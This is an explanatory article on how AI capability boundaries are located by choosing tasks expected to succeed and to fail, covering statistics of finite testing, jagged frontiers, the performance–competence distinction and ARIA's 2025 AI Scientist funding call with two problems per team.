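# Testing the limits of AI systems with tasks chosen to succeed and tasks chosen to fail

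## What a capability boundary is and how tasks are chosen to find it

AI evaluation means setting tasks for an AI system and scoring the results to learn what the system can do. Evaluators usually set many tasks and report the share the system completed. Some instead pick one task they expect the system to complete and one they expect it to fail, run both, and compare the results with their forecast. The UK research agency ARIA used this design in 2025, when it asked each team applying for funding to provide one problem its system could solve and one it might not.

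An AI system's capability boundary is the region of tasks in which its chance of success falls from high to low. For example, a software agent might have to move through a simulated arena to reach a reward. In the easy task, the reward is large and a few steps ahead. In the hard task, it is small, distant and behind the agent's starting position. An evaluator expects the agent to complete the easy task and fail the hard one. If repeated runs confirm this, the agent's boundary lies somewhere between the two tasks, as the reward gets smaller, farther away and out of view.

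### Capability, performance and difficulty

Performance is what a system did on a particular occasion, while capability is what it can do under stated conditions. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on testing artificial systems for awareness, cites Harding and Sharadin's 2024 definition, under which a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". One lucky answer therefore does not establish a capability, nor does one failure under poor conditions rule it out. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) illustrates the difference with mazes. The number of mazes a system solved on a test measures its performance, while the size of the largest maze it can reliably solve measures its capability. The capability measure is more useful because it also applies to mazes outside the test, but it is harder to obtain because the evaluator has to understand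 how size makes a maze difficult.

A capability boundary depends on the stated conditions of the test. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget that an evaluator uses to get a system's best performance. The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this software "scaffolding" and gives the example of a calculator app that improves a system's arithmetic. Because a different harness can move the boundary, the boundary is a property of the model and its harness together.

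Elicitation can lead evaluators to underestimate or overestimate a model's abilities. An evaluator who uses default settings may miss some of those abilities. One who keeps adjusting the prompts until the model passes a particular set of questions may get a score that holds only for those questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten government members, recommends as a starting point that evaluators tune on 70–80% of the questions and report results only on the separate 20–30%. The guide ranks failing to separate the two sets among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

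Difficulty is how demanding a task is. Evaluators measure it by human judgement, by how often AI systems fail, or by a feature of the task, such as the size of a maze. These measures can give different results. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) estimated how hard each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was for 22 language models. The estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned. This may be because different questions are hard for people and for models, or because the labels are wrong even for people.

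A success curve plots the chance of success against difficulty. It typically starts near 100%, bends downward and ends near zero. The boundary is usually a region rather than a point, and it is wider when the curve falls more gradually. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how language models learn to reason, sorts tasks into three groups by a model's chance of solving them: infeasible (close to zero), feasible (above a chosen threshold) and transitional (in between). The label "infeasible" is a statistical judgement. If a model fails a task in all 128 attempts, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 3/128, or 2.3%. A model with that success rate would still solve the task about once in every 43 attempts.

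### Why an average score does not locate a boundary

*Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that navigates to a reward in 50 of 100 trials, for a score of 50%. The evaluators then add 1,000 easy trials in which the reward lies directly in front of the agent. If it passes all of them, its score rises to about 95% (1,050 of 1,100 trials). The score rises only because the mix of tasks has changed, since the agent and its boundary are the same as before.

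Two systems can also reach the same average in different ways. Burnell and colleagues describe two self-driving cars with equal success rates. One drives almost perfectly in good visibility but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog. The other drives fairly well in any weather but occasionally crashes, seemingly at random. Only the first car has a boundary that its owner can learn and stay within.

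Burnell and colleagues tested the idea on data from the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition in which software agents faced tasks adapted from research on animal cognition. They took 68 agents and 99 of the simplest tasks, and recorded the size of each task's reward, its distance, and whether it was in front of the agent or behind. Two agents, Sparklemotion and Juohmaru, had similar success rates. Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, and its results worsened predictably as rewards got smaller or farther away, while Sparklemotion's successes followed no clear pattern. The researchers then tried to predict a quarter of the results, which they had held back. Predictions from each agent's average score were wrong 33.6% of the time. Adding the three task features reduced the error to 20.6%.

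Burnell and colleagues also computed a capability score that gives each combination of task features equal weight, however many tasks have that combination. Across the 68 agents, this score correlated with the plain success rate at 0.96, so either number would have been adequate for ranking these agents on this test. The difference between them matters when the mix of tasks changes, or when someone wants to predict how an agent will do on a particular task.

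NIST found that a set of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Results on word problems about small tables varied more from question to question, while results on judging whether arguments were logically valid varied more when the same question was repeated. An evaluator looking for a boundary would therefore learn more from sorting the table questions into easy and hard ones than from sorting the logic questions, though the averages don't show this.

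### Four ways to choose tasks

The simplest method is to sample tasks from a defined domain, such as secondary-school algebra, and measure how often the system succeeds. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the latter are more uncertain because the benchmark is only one possible sample from that population. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly across the population.

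Evaluators can also predict outcomes and choose tasks on both sides of the expected boundary. This paired-task design tests whether the boundary lies where people think it does, so it tests the forecaster as well as the system. ARIA's call is one example, and another is a 2023 experiment that gave management consultants one set of tasks within an AI system's reach and one task beyond it. The result depends heavily on which tasks the forecaster picks, since a trivial task and a hopeless one will confirm almost any forecast of where the boundary lies.

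A third approach is to run chosen models on a pool of candidate tasks and keep only the tasks they got wrong. Evaluators can use this set to study what those models cannot yet do and whether later models do better. The set doesn't show how common failure is, because the successes have been thrown away. Later models may also score well on it without gaining the ability it was meant to test. Hernández-Orallo describes this problem with the Winograd Schema Challenge in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD. The challenge is a set of pronoun puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. Its designers built the puzzles by hand and did not filter them by model failures, but they had a similar aim. Several AI systems later scored very well by exploiting statistical patterns in the wording, without the common-sense reasoning that the puzzles were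 supposed to measure.

Finally, evaluators can arrange tasks by difficulty and test the system along the whole scale to find the level at which it goes from passing to failing. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, argue that tasks are most informative when a model passes them about half the time. A task that the model nearly always passes, or nearly always fails, shows little beyond the result on that task. They point to Claude Opus and Qwen Plus, which scored 91.3% and 90.4% on the GPQA science benchmark but differed by over 20% on a harder successor. Both models were too close to the maximum score on the easier benchmark for the difference to show.

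### The jagged frontier

A scale of difficulty is most useful if a system passes everything below some level and fails everything above it, but current AI systems often do not behave this way. Gans, in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), describes how a model can answer one prompt correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. The term "jagged technological frontier", which comes from the consultant experiment, describes a boundary where tasks that look equally hard to people fall on different sides. Gans credits the related phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

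The pattern is older than language models and has persisted even as AI has improved greatly. Computers surpassed the best human chess players in the late 1990s, but, as Hernández-Orallo notes, reaching human level at Go, a game that looks similar, took about 20 more years and a completely different approach. The second International AI Safety Report, in an extract reproduced by the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), describes systems that achieve gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still fail at some seemingly simple tasks.

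Some of the unevenness follows a pattern. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates the abilities of several AI systems on eight dimensions. The systems differed in overall level, but they were generally strong on language, factual memory and social cognition, and weak on planning actions and on object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. Two tasks that look equally hard to a person can therefore fall on different sides of the boundary if one needs only language and the other needs planning. Other unevenness is harder to predict. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects cases from the literature in which larger models did worse than smaller ones on particular benchmarks, or in which accuracy declined as a model used more computation on a problem.

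Weak intermediate steps may be part of the explanation. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) trained a network on an artificial task in which it had to work out sums from a board of records, then combine one of them with information from earlier boards to predict the next board. Learning to predict gave the network only a patchy grasp of the sums, and the gaps accounted for some but not all of its wrong predictions. The researchers knew which sums mattered there, but nobody usually knows what the equivalent steps are in a large commercial model, so an evaluator cannot easily tell from the wording of two tasks that one of them depends on a weak step.

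The idea of a boundary is still useful, but it is doubtful that tasks can be ranked on a single scale from easy to hard. For example, the failures of the car that struggles on winding roads in fog would look erratic if plotted against visibility alone, because it drives some foggy roads well and others badly, but they would fall in one corner of a plot of visibility and road shape. A boundary that looks jagged on one scale may be fairly smooth on two or three, provided the evaluator has found the right ones.

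### What a finite number of tests can establish

A capability claim usually covers far more tasks than anyone can run. "This system can add" covers every pair of numbers, including pairs no one has tried. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* when a limited number of queries can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. They assume that the evaluator knows exactly what the family contains but cannot look inside the model. The answer depends on whether the claim concerns average success or correctness on every task.

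Averages are the easier case because, if an evaluator draws tasks at random from one fixed source, the sample average approaches the true average however the model works internally. Estimation becomes harder with several sources, such as hospitals with different patients. To estimate the average score at each of m unrelated sources to within an error of ε, an evaluator needs a number of tests proportional to m/ε², which is no better than testing each source separately. If the sources overlap, a shared pool of tests can replace much of the separate testing, and the number needed becomes proportional to (1 + V) × log(m/δ)/ε², where δ is the accepted chance of a wrong result and V measures how poorly the best single pool covers its worst-covered source. When V stays small, doubling the number of sources adds only a modest number of tests.

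It can be hard to establish through testing that a system always gets a task right. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of simple programs, no practical number of outside tests can reliably tell a perfect program from one with many errors. The proof compares a program that never fails with one that fails only on a hidden, unbroken run of inputs. Both programs give identical answers until a test lands in that run, and choosing each test based on earlier results does not help.

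Suppose the inputs to a small problem are strings of 40 binary digits, of which there are about 1.1 trillion, and the faulty program fails on 274,877 consecutive ones. A million tests have at most about a one-in-four chance of hitting any of them. If all million tests succeed, the evaluator still cannot tell whether the program never fails or fails on more than a quarter of a million inputs. But a million random tests without a failure do support the claim that the program fails on fewer than about three inputs in a million. That may be all a user needs, though it offers little reassurance if the failures are serious or an attacker is looking for them.

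Wu and colleagues prove this for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. They expect similar limits for neural networks but have not proved them. They also give an exception, the parity function, which checks whether a chosen set of digits contains an odd number of ones. If an evaluator knows in advance that a program computes some parity function, but not which, testing works because any wrong choice of digits produces wrong answers on exactly half of all inputs. Twenty random tests would miss such an error only about once in a million times.

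A difficulty scale rests on a similar assumption. An evaluator who sees a system solve hard problems and concludes that it can solve easier ones is assuming that failures are concentrated among the hard problems. On a jagged frontier, the system also fails some easy tasks, so the evaluator can't assume that it will succeed on untested ones, just as a tester can't assume that the faulty program will handle untested inputs correctly.

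## What one expected success and one expected failure can prove

The smallest paired-task design runs one easy task and one hard task, once each. The system can pass both, fail both, pass only the easy one, or pass only the hard one. Each outcome is evidence about both the system and the evaluator's judgement, and a single pair is often not enough to separate the two.

### The four outcomes

If the system passes the easy task and fails the hard one, as forecast, the result is consistent with a capability boundary between the two. But the evaluator already believed there was one, so the result should change their mind very little.

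When the system passes both tasks, the evaluator has probably underestimated it or overestimated the difficulty of the hard task. The pair then gives no upper limit on what the system can do. The evaluator should also check whether the system could have found the hard task's solution somewhere, such as in its training data. The transcript of the run may still help show how capable the system is. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found signs of models' capability in transcripts from benchmarks on which the models already score near the maximum. In some domains, the signs were in the models' reasoning and tool use but not in their messages.

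When the system fails both tasks, even the easy one may be beyond its ability. But a single fault, such as a missing file or a scorer that rejects correct answers, could also have caused both failures. A quick check is to use the same setup to run a third task that the system has passed many times before.

Failing the easy task and passing the hard one is the outcome that fits least well with a single scale of difficulty. The evaluator may have ranked the tasks in the wrong order, or in an order that is right for people but not for this system, as happens on a jagged frontier. The system may also have failed an easy task it normally passes, or memorised the answer to the hard one. The evaluator would have to rerun both tasks before choosing between these explanations.

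### How surprising each outcome is

The standard measure of how surprising an event is when it happens is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the evaluator gave it beforehand. An event with a 50% chance carries one bit of surprise, an event with a 25% chance carries two, and a certain event carries none.

Suppose the evaluator gives the system a 90% chance of passing the easy task and a 20% chance of passing the hard one. The four outcomes then look like this:

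| Easy task | Hard task | Chance under the forecasts | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | 72% | 0.15 + 0.32 = 0.47 |
| Pass | Pass | 18% | 0.15 + 2.32 = 2.47 |
| Fail | Fail | 8% | 3.32 + 0.32 = 3.64 |
| Fail | Pass | 2% | 3.32 + 2.32 = 5.64 |

The expected outcome carries less than half a bit of information, while a failure on the easy task alone carries 3.3 bits and a success on the hard task alone carries 2.3. The table multiplies the two forecasts, which assumes that the result on one task would not change the forecast for the other, but in practice it usually would. An evaluator who saw the system fail the easy task would more strongly expect it to fail the hard one, so two failures would be less surprising than the table suggests, and a failure on the easy task followed by a success on the hard one would be more surprising.

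How much an evaluator learns from a result depends on what else could explain it, not just on how surprising it is. Suppose the 20% forecast of success comes from uncertainty about how strong the system is. The evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that the system is weak and would pass the hard task 10% of the time, and a 20% chance that it is strong and would pass 60% of the time. The expected failure would lower the probability that the system is strong from 20% to 10%, while an unexpected pass would raise it to 60%, a change four times as large.

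An evaluator learns most from a pair of tasks, one expected to succeed and one expected to fail, when a forecast turns out to be wrong, provided that the test itself worked. If the evaluator forecasts a 99% chance of success on a trivial task and a 1% chance on a hopeless one, seeing both expected results provides only 0.03 bits of information in total. A task provides the most information on average, one bit, when the forecast chance of success is 50%.

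This works only if the evaluator writes down a probability before the run. "The system might not solve this" could mean a 45% chance of success or a 5% chance, and a success would carry 1.2 bits of surprise in the first case and 4.3 in the second. After the run, the evaluator can easily misremember having expected the result. Scoring forecasts by their surprise, where lower is better, also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% can expect an average of 0.72 bits of surprise by reporting 20%, but 1.34 bits by reporting 1%. One success on a task with a 20% forecast does not show that the forecast was bad, because one in five such tasks should succeed.

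### What one attempt says about a success rate

A single result, even a surprising one, is weak evidence of how often a system would pass a task. If the system's true chance of passing is p, it will fail n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%, or 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This bound is 95% after one failure in one attempt and about 26% after ten failures in ten attempts, and it takes 59 straight failures to bring it below 5%. By the same arithmetic, one pass in one attempt gives a lower bound of 5%, and ten passes in ten attempts give a lower bound of about 74%.

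After one run of each task, the success rate could be anything above 5% on the easy task and anything below 95% on the hard one. These ranges overlap too much for the evaluator to conclude that the system finds the hard task harder. A system with a 50% chance on each task would produce both expected results one time in four. Three runs of each would be far more convincing, because a system that was equally good at both tasks would pass all three easy runs and fail all three hard ones at most one time in 64.

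The bounds assume that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. If the evaluator has turned off the randomness in a model's output, the model may give the same wrong answer ten times, and ten failures then provide no more evidence than one. A faulty scorer would also make every attempt fail. The bounds also leave out anything the evaluator knew beforehand. Someone with good reasons for a 20% forecast should not start treating 90% as plausible after a failure, but those reasons did not come from the test.

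### From one success to a general ability

People often infer from one solved problem that a system can solve other problems of that kind. This inference holds only if the success was not luck, it came from the ability in question, and the other problems require much the same ability.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin start with what they call a naive protocol, in which an evaluator runs one query and declares the ability present or absent. They illustrate its faults with Kevin, an imaginary man who says he can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If he is tested on one vase, he has an even chance of being right by guessing. If he judges ten vases correctly, luck is a poor explanation, because a guesser would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right.

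Repetition does not show that Kevin was detecting forgeries. He may have seen these vases before and memorised the answers, or he may have been picking out the vases in the worst condition, which in this collection happen to be the forgeries. Harding and Sharadin give the similar case of BERT, an early language model. It scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another, largely because simple rules, such as looking for shared words, usually gave the right answer.

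To test whether a model's correct answer comes from the ability in question, Harding and Sharadin propose making one change to the problem that should alter the answer and another that should not. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, and asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model with a hidden instruction to reply 57 to everything would fail the first check, and a model with an instruction to pick a random number between 50 and 60 would probably fail the second. The test is easy to run, but Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that it doesn't suit every ability. In translation, for example, almost any change to the sentence changes the correct answer. It is also unclear how much an evaluator must reword a problem to be sure that the model has not memorised it.

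Requiring the system to solve the problem as a person would be too strict, and Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call this "mechanistic chauvinism". A model with a general method for addition can add, even if no human has ever used that method, whereas a model that looks up sums in a table of memorised answers cannot, because it has no way of dealing with a sum that is missing from the table.

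Comparisons with people are most misleading when they are used to support the remaining premise, that other problems of the kind require much the same thing. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* reports the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that when a person performs one intellectually demanding task, we can reasonably assume they can perform many others, but that the same assumption fails for machines. The inference works for people because we know from long experience which human abilities go together. Evaluators know much less about which abilities go together in AI systems, and what they do know about jagged frontiers should make them cautious.

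Sometimes the general claim is unnecessary. *Just aware enough* reports Hernández-Orallo's view that evaluators should test specialised systems on particular tasks and more general systems on abilities. If Kevin has memorised every vase an auctioneer will ever show him, he can do the job perfectly well, although he would be useless anywhere else.

### From one failure to a limit

The opposite argument is that the system lacks the ability because it failed the task. This assumes that the failure was not an accident, that the task demanded little besides the ability, and that the conditions were good enough for the system to use it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists three ordinary reasons why a model may fail a single test item: its output varies from run to run, the wording is ambiguous, or the scoring software misreads the answer. It therefore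 treats one failure as an observation rather than a diagnosis, and looks for a consistent pattern across similar items.

The other two assumptions depend on the difference between capability and performance. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced a similar distinction, now used in cognitive science, between performance and competence (a system's underlying knowledge). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines should make the same distinction. Babies, for example, stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests they know that unsupported objects fall. They still drop their favourite toys, but this may be because they have poor control of their hands.

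Other failures do reflect a missing ability. Firestone's example is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom researchers raised among people. They taught him American Sign Language because chimpanzees might fail to learn to speak only for lack of the right vocal tract. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Signing had removed the most obvious obstacle, so his failure was better evidence of a limit than a chimpanzee's failure to speak would have been.

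Language models face obstacles of their own, and Millière and Rathkopf describe three:

- A test may demand an extra skill. Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether models track grammar in two ways. They asked the models which of two sentences was better English, and they also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to each sentence. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the answers did.
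- The model may not have enough computation. One experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the "____ were too big". With a few internal processing steps it preferred "jars", and with more steps it switched to the correct "glow sticks".
- Another process may interfere. Small networks that have learned a general method for a type of addition can still give wrong answers, because sums they memorised earlier in training get in the way.

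*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that human participants often get instructions and practice trials while models get neither, so comparing the two may be unfair. Researchers have misread real failures for reasons like these.

A defender of the system can also use the distinction as an excuse, blaming any failure on some obstacle that nobody has yet removed. One reply is that a limit always holds relative to stated conditions. An evaluator can report that a particular model, with a given harness and computing budget, failed a task in all ten attempts. That limit is useful to anyone who plans to use the model that way, even if the model might do better with more help. Harding and Sharadin similarly separate an ability in general from an ability in one deployment. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful output from a model, the model would keep its general ability to produce such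 outputs, but the model and filter together would lack it.

The wider claim that a system cannot do something at all is much harder to support. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions, so denying the ability means claiming that no such set exists. Their procedure has the evaluator try several sets. A negative verdict applies only to those, though it becomes more credible as the evaluator removes more of the likely obstacles.

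Firestone's main example of a deep machine failure shows why the conditions matter. In 2018 Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional neural networks, a type widely used to recognise images, to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. All nine did little or no better than chance. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was still at chance after a million. Firestone looked for an obstacle that might explain this. He ruled out poor eyesight, and noted that the networks had the same two possible answers as people and that even ducklings and insects can manage similar tasks. He concluded that the difference was probably deep, but allowed that another test might still reveal the ability.

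Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, retested the network designs that Kim and colleagues had used, with two, four or six convolutional layers. After ordinary training on ten versions of the problem, each with a different type of shape, the networks generally performed at chance. The researchers then trained them on the same images by meta-learning, which looks for starting settings from which a network can learn each version quickly. The six-layer network became almost perfectly accurate. It also reached about 95% or more on all but three of the versions that the researchers had left out of its training.

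The limit that Firestone described therefore applied to networks with ordinary training, but not to every network of that design. The new results do not show that the earlier networks had a hidden ability to tell same from different, because the two kinds of training produced different internal settings. The six-layer network also needed thousands of practice rounds, so it did not learn as quickly as people do. The two-layer network stayed at chance on most versions even with the new method, so a report of the limit has to state the number of layers as well as the kind of training.

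### From the pair to a cause

If a system passes one task and fails another, an evaluator who concludes that it "can handle short problems but not long ones" is making a claim about a cause. That claim requires that the system's success rates on the two tasks really differ, which one run of each cannot establish, and that length is the only relevant difference between the tasks. Two tasks chosen because one looks easy and the other looks hard will almost always differ in several ways.

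For example, the software agent's easy and hard tasks in the arena differ in the size, distance and position of the reward. If the agent passes the easy task and fails the hard one, the cause could be any one of these features, any two together, or all three. The two results fit all seven explanations equally well. The evaluator has run only two of the eight tasks that the possible combinations of these features would give.

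Adding more tasks does not help if the features keep changing together. In the 99 arena tasks that Burnell and colleagues studied, distant rewards tended to be behind the agent, with a correlation of 0.66. Their work also points to a problem with testing more advanced abilities. If a test of object permanence requires an agent to walk to a hidden object, an agent that cannot find its way there will fail whether or not it has object permanence. If the easy task in the pair used a visible object a few steps away, the evaluator could easily mistake this navigation failure for a lack of object permanence.

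Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute of this kind over whether language models can reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues (2023) gave models letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. The models did as well as the average person or better. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

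Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled alphabet was not only unfamiliar but also forced the models to count positions in a list, which they did poorly without a tool for running code. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet while they do it. Either a weakness in analogy or a weakness in counting could explain the drop in performance, and the original comparison could not distinguish between them. Giving the models a tool that counts for them should remove most of the drop if counting is the problem, but leave most of it if analogy is. Matched versions of one task can avoid this ambiguity if the evaluator manages to change one feature without changing anything else.

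If an evaluator adds a component to a system and the system then passes the hard task, the component was enough to make the difference in that system, but another system may pass without it. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from visual reasoning. Earlier researchers had suggested that visual reasoning tasks require feedback, in which later stages of a network send signals back to earlier ones, but Funke and colleagues found that feedback might not be necessary.

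## The ARIA call that asked each team for two problems

In October 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK research funder, invited proposals from teams that already had a working "AI Scientist". ARIA used this term for a system that carries out the whole research cycle, from forming a hypothesis through running experiments to writing the report. ARIA's *AI Scientist Call* (2025) required each team to propose a base problem that it was confident its system could solve and a harder extension problem that the system might struggle to solve.

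### What ARIA asked for

Applicants to ARIA's call needed an AI Scientist that could already attempt a research problem, and they had to supply evidence of what it could do. ARIA was not offering money to build one. Universities, companies, charities and individuals from any country could apply. The system could be a chain of separate modules and could run on an existing language model such as GPT-4 or Claude.

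The experiments had to involve a real laboratory. One applicant asked whether a project could run entirely on computers, using medical images, and leave laboratory work for later. ARIA replied that the system had to engage with a lab, in an answer published on 10 November in version 2.0 of the *AI Scientist Call* (2025). People could set the initial direction of the research and carry out some of the experimental steps, but the system had to suggest and design the experiments itself and write most of the report. The report had to state clearly what any human had done.

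Each team could receive up to £500,000, including taxes, for at most nine months. In return, it had to give ARIA a hypothesis with the first experiments ready to run, then completed experiments with an interpretation of the early data, and finally a report. ARIA wanted the projects to start in January 2026. Its staff would hold "bi-monthly" progress meetings with each team, which probably means every two months, and would visit each team once to verify that the AI system was doing the work.

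ARIA's examples of suitable problems included finding a new drug target for a disease in women's health and checking it in human cells, and improving the thin films used in solar cells. It did not sort these into base and extension problems. When an applicant asked whether the extension had to build on the base, ARIA left the choice to the teams but said the extension would probably be a harder or more generic development of the base. It expected the base problem to be feasible and important, and the extension to be technically ambitious and have a much higher impact.

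### Why ARIA wanted two problems

The work is led by Ant Rowstron, a computer scientist who joined ARIA as chief technology officer in June 2025 after 26 years at Microsoft Research. In *Why we're exploring AI Scientists*, Rowstron (2025) wrote that there was a lot of hype about AI scientists and that he was not sure anyone knew where the frontier was. ARIA would therefore test both what the systems could reliably do and where they reached their limits.

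Rowstron especially wanted to know whether an AI Scientist whose experiment failed could work out why and design a better one, as a good scientist does. The extension problem marks an upper limit, and it also makes failures likely enough for ARIA to see how the system handles them. Rowstron also asked whether AI Scientists could make results in the life sciences easier to reproduce by logging every variable, and whether they could connect fields whose researchers usually work in separate laboratories.

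In Decoding Science's *On AI Scientists with ARIA’s Antony Rowstron and Aayush Chadha*, an interview from November 2025, Rowstron said that the two problems would show where applicants saw the limits of their systems and help ARIA tell marketing from reality. He would count the call as a success if ARIA gained a realistic picture of current capabilities, learned how to evaluate such systems, and found teams that could join its later programmes. Chadha, who works with him on the call, said one example of success would be an AI Scientist making real progress on one of ARIA's own problems sooner than ARIA would have expected from a human-led team.

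ARIA judged proposals on four criteria:

- evidence that the system could do the proposed work, and how much of the research cycle it automated;
- how novel, ambitious, clearly defined and suitable for the system the research problem was;
- how much ARIA would learn about the role of AI Scientists in research;
- whether the costs were reasonable.

ARIA did not assign fixed weights to the criteria. Reviewers scored each criterion and the proposal as a whole, and the final score reflected their overall view rather than a sum or an average. ARIA expected good proposals to be much stronger on some criteria than on others. This flexibility suits an exploratory call but makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a team won because its system was capable or because its problem was interesting.

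### From 245 applications to 12 projects

ARIA planned to spend £3 million on five or six projects. It received 245 applications, its largest response to any call. ARIA's *AI in Science* page says that it doubled the budget to £6 million and funded 12 projects, about one application in 20, because of the level of interest and the field's pace of progress. The average award was £500,000, the most the rules allowed. ARIA increased the budget because the proposals looked promising, before any project had produced results that could show how well the systems performed.

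The original timetable gave ARIA two weeks, from 14 to 28 November, to choose among the proposals, although ARIA reserved the right to change the dates if many arrived. At two pages each, 245 proposals come to 490 pages, excluding references. ARIA could invite applicants to a meeting, but on that timetable reviewers would have had to rely heavily on evidence applicants supplied, such as publications and short case studies.

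Choosing the most impressive of many such proposals creates a "winner's curse". Some proposals look strong because the system is strong, and others because the team has overestimated it. A funder that picks the top 5% will select a disproportionate number of both. The 12 systems may therefore do worse on their base problems than their teams expect, even if the average applicant was realistic.

The 245 pairs of problems would be interesting evidence of where hundreds of developers thought the limits of their systems lay in late 2025. ARIA's published list of the 12 funded projects includes their titles and leaders, but not their base and extension problems.

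### Four of the funded projects

The project with the fullest public account is Silico Habilis, which studies endometriosis, a painful condition that affects about 190 million women and girls. Deep Origin, a company in San Francisco, supplies the AI system, and Arctoris, in Oxford, supplies a robotic laboratory. According to Femtech Insider, the project received £500,000 from ARIA and aims to identify a new drug target (usually a protein that a drug could act on) and a validated molecule by the end of the year. Deep Origin's *Can AI Shrink the Drug Development Timelines for Endometriosis?* (2026) mentions only the target. The target may be the base problem and the molecule the extension, but neither account says so.

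A team that found a target but no molecule would have succeeded by only one of the two accounts. ARIA's published rules do not require applicants to state in advance what result would count as solving a problem, although the contracts may.

Lila Sciences, a US company, is developing AI NanoScientist to improve quantum dots, tiny semiconductor particles used in displays and solar cells. Rafa Gómez-Bombarelli of Lila and Milad Abolhasani lead the project. In Infobae's *El Reino Unido liderará la automatización de experimentos científicos con 12 proyectos* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, Gómez-Bombarelli says the grant will let the team build a loop of AI and robotics around one scientific problem, gather evidence that it works, and document it so that others can reproduce it.

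At the University of Liverpool, Andrew Cooper and Gabriella Pizzuto are working on a mobile robot chemist. Infobae reports that it can run several experiments at once and that a model which interprets both images and text will help it notice and correct mistakes. This is close to Rowstron's question about failure, but recovering from a dropped vial is much easier than recovering from a wrong hypothesis, and a robot could become very good at handling dropped vials without showing any ability to revise a hypothesis.

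The London start-up behind ThetaWorld uses language models to design experiments on the chemical and physical interactions that affect battery performance, and tests the designs in a fully automated laboratory. The remaining projects include work on Alzheimer's disease, cancer vaccines, microbial protein and the delivery of DNA into cells. Public descriptions give only each project's field and goal, which is too little to judge how far apart a team's two problems are.

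### What results are public

A project that began in January 2026 had to report by October 2026 at the latest. The updates on ARIA's *AI in Science* page include no final report or overall synthesis, and the latest dated one is from 5 June 2026. There seems to be no public record of any of the 12 systems solving, or failing to solve, either of its problems.

Silico Habilis has published interim work. Deep Origin's *Endometriosis Target Discovery* describes an AI agent that collected 10,539 research papers and data on proteins, drugs, genes and clinical trials. The agent extracted 323 candidate targets, narrowed them to 178 based on safety and how easily a drug could act on them, and wrote a report on each.

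The agent also scored each target on two scales. A protein passes on "druggability" only if a crystal structure shows a small molecule attached to it, or if it has a well-defined pocket where crystallography has confirmed that small molecules bind. It passes on novelty only if no selective drug that targets it is in late trials or on the market for any disease, and no drug that targets it has reached phase 2 trials for endometriosis. These rules favour proteins that chemists already know how to bind but that few companies have pursued. Narrowing the search this way is sensible for a nine-month project, though it makes the problem easier than searching among all proteins.

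Deep Origin's account is evidence that the agent can read and filter a large literature. It does not show that the agent's judgements are right, because it includes no laboratory results for any of the 178 targets. It is also the company's description of its own system.

Rowstron has made broader claims. *Ant Rowstron on What happens when you let an AI run a science lab*, Foresight Institute's summary of a podcast, says that he points to concrete results from automated laboratories, including personalised cancer vaccines designed by AI and molecules that stimulate the immune response to new viruses "in 48 hours". The summary does not make clear whether the 48 hours is the time taken to find the molecules or the time they take to act. It also does not connect either result to a particular team's base or extension problem. Rowstron knows the projects well, but he also runs the programme, and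 the summary mentions no outside check.

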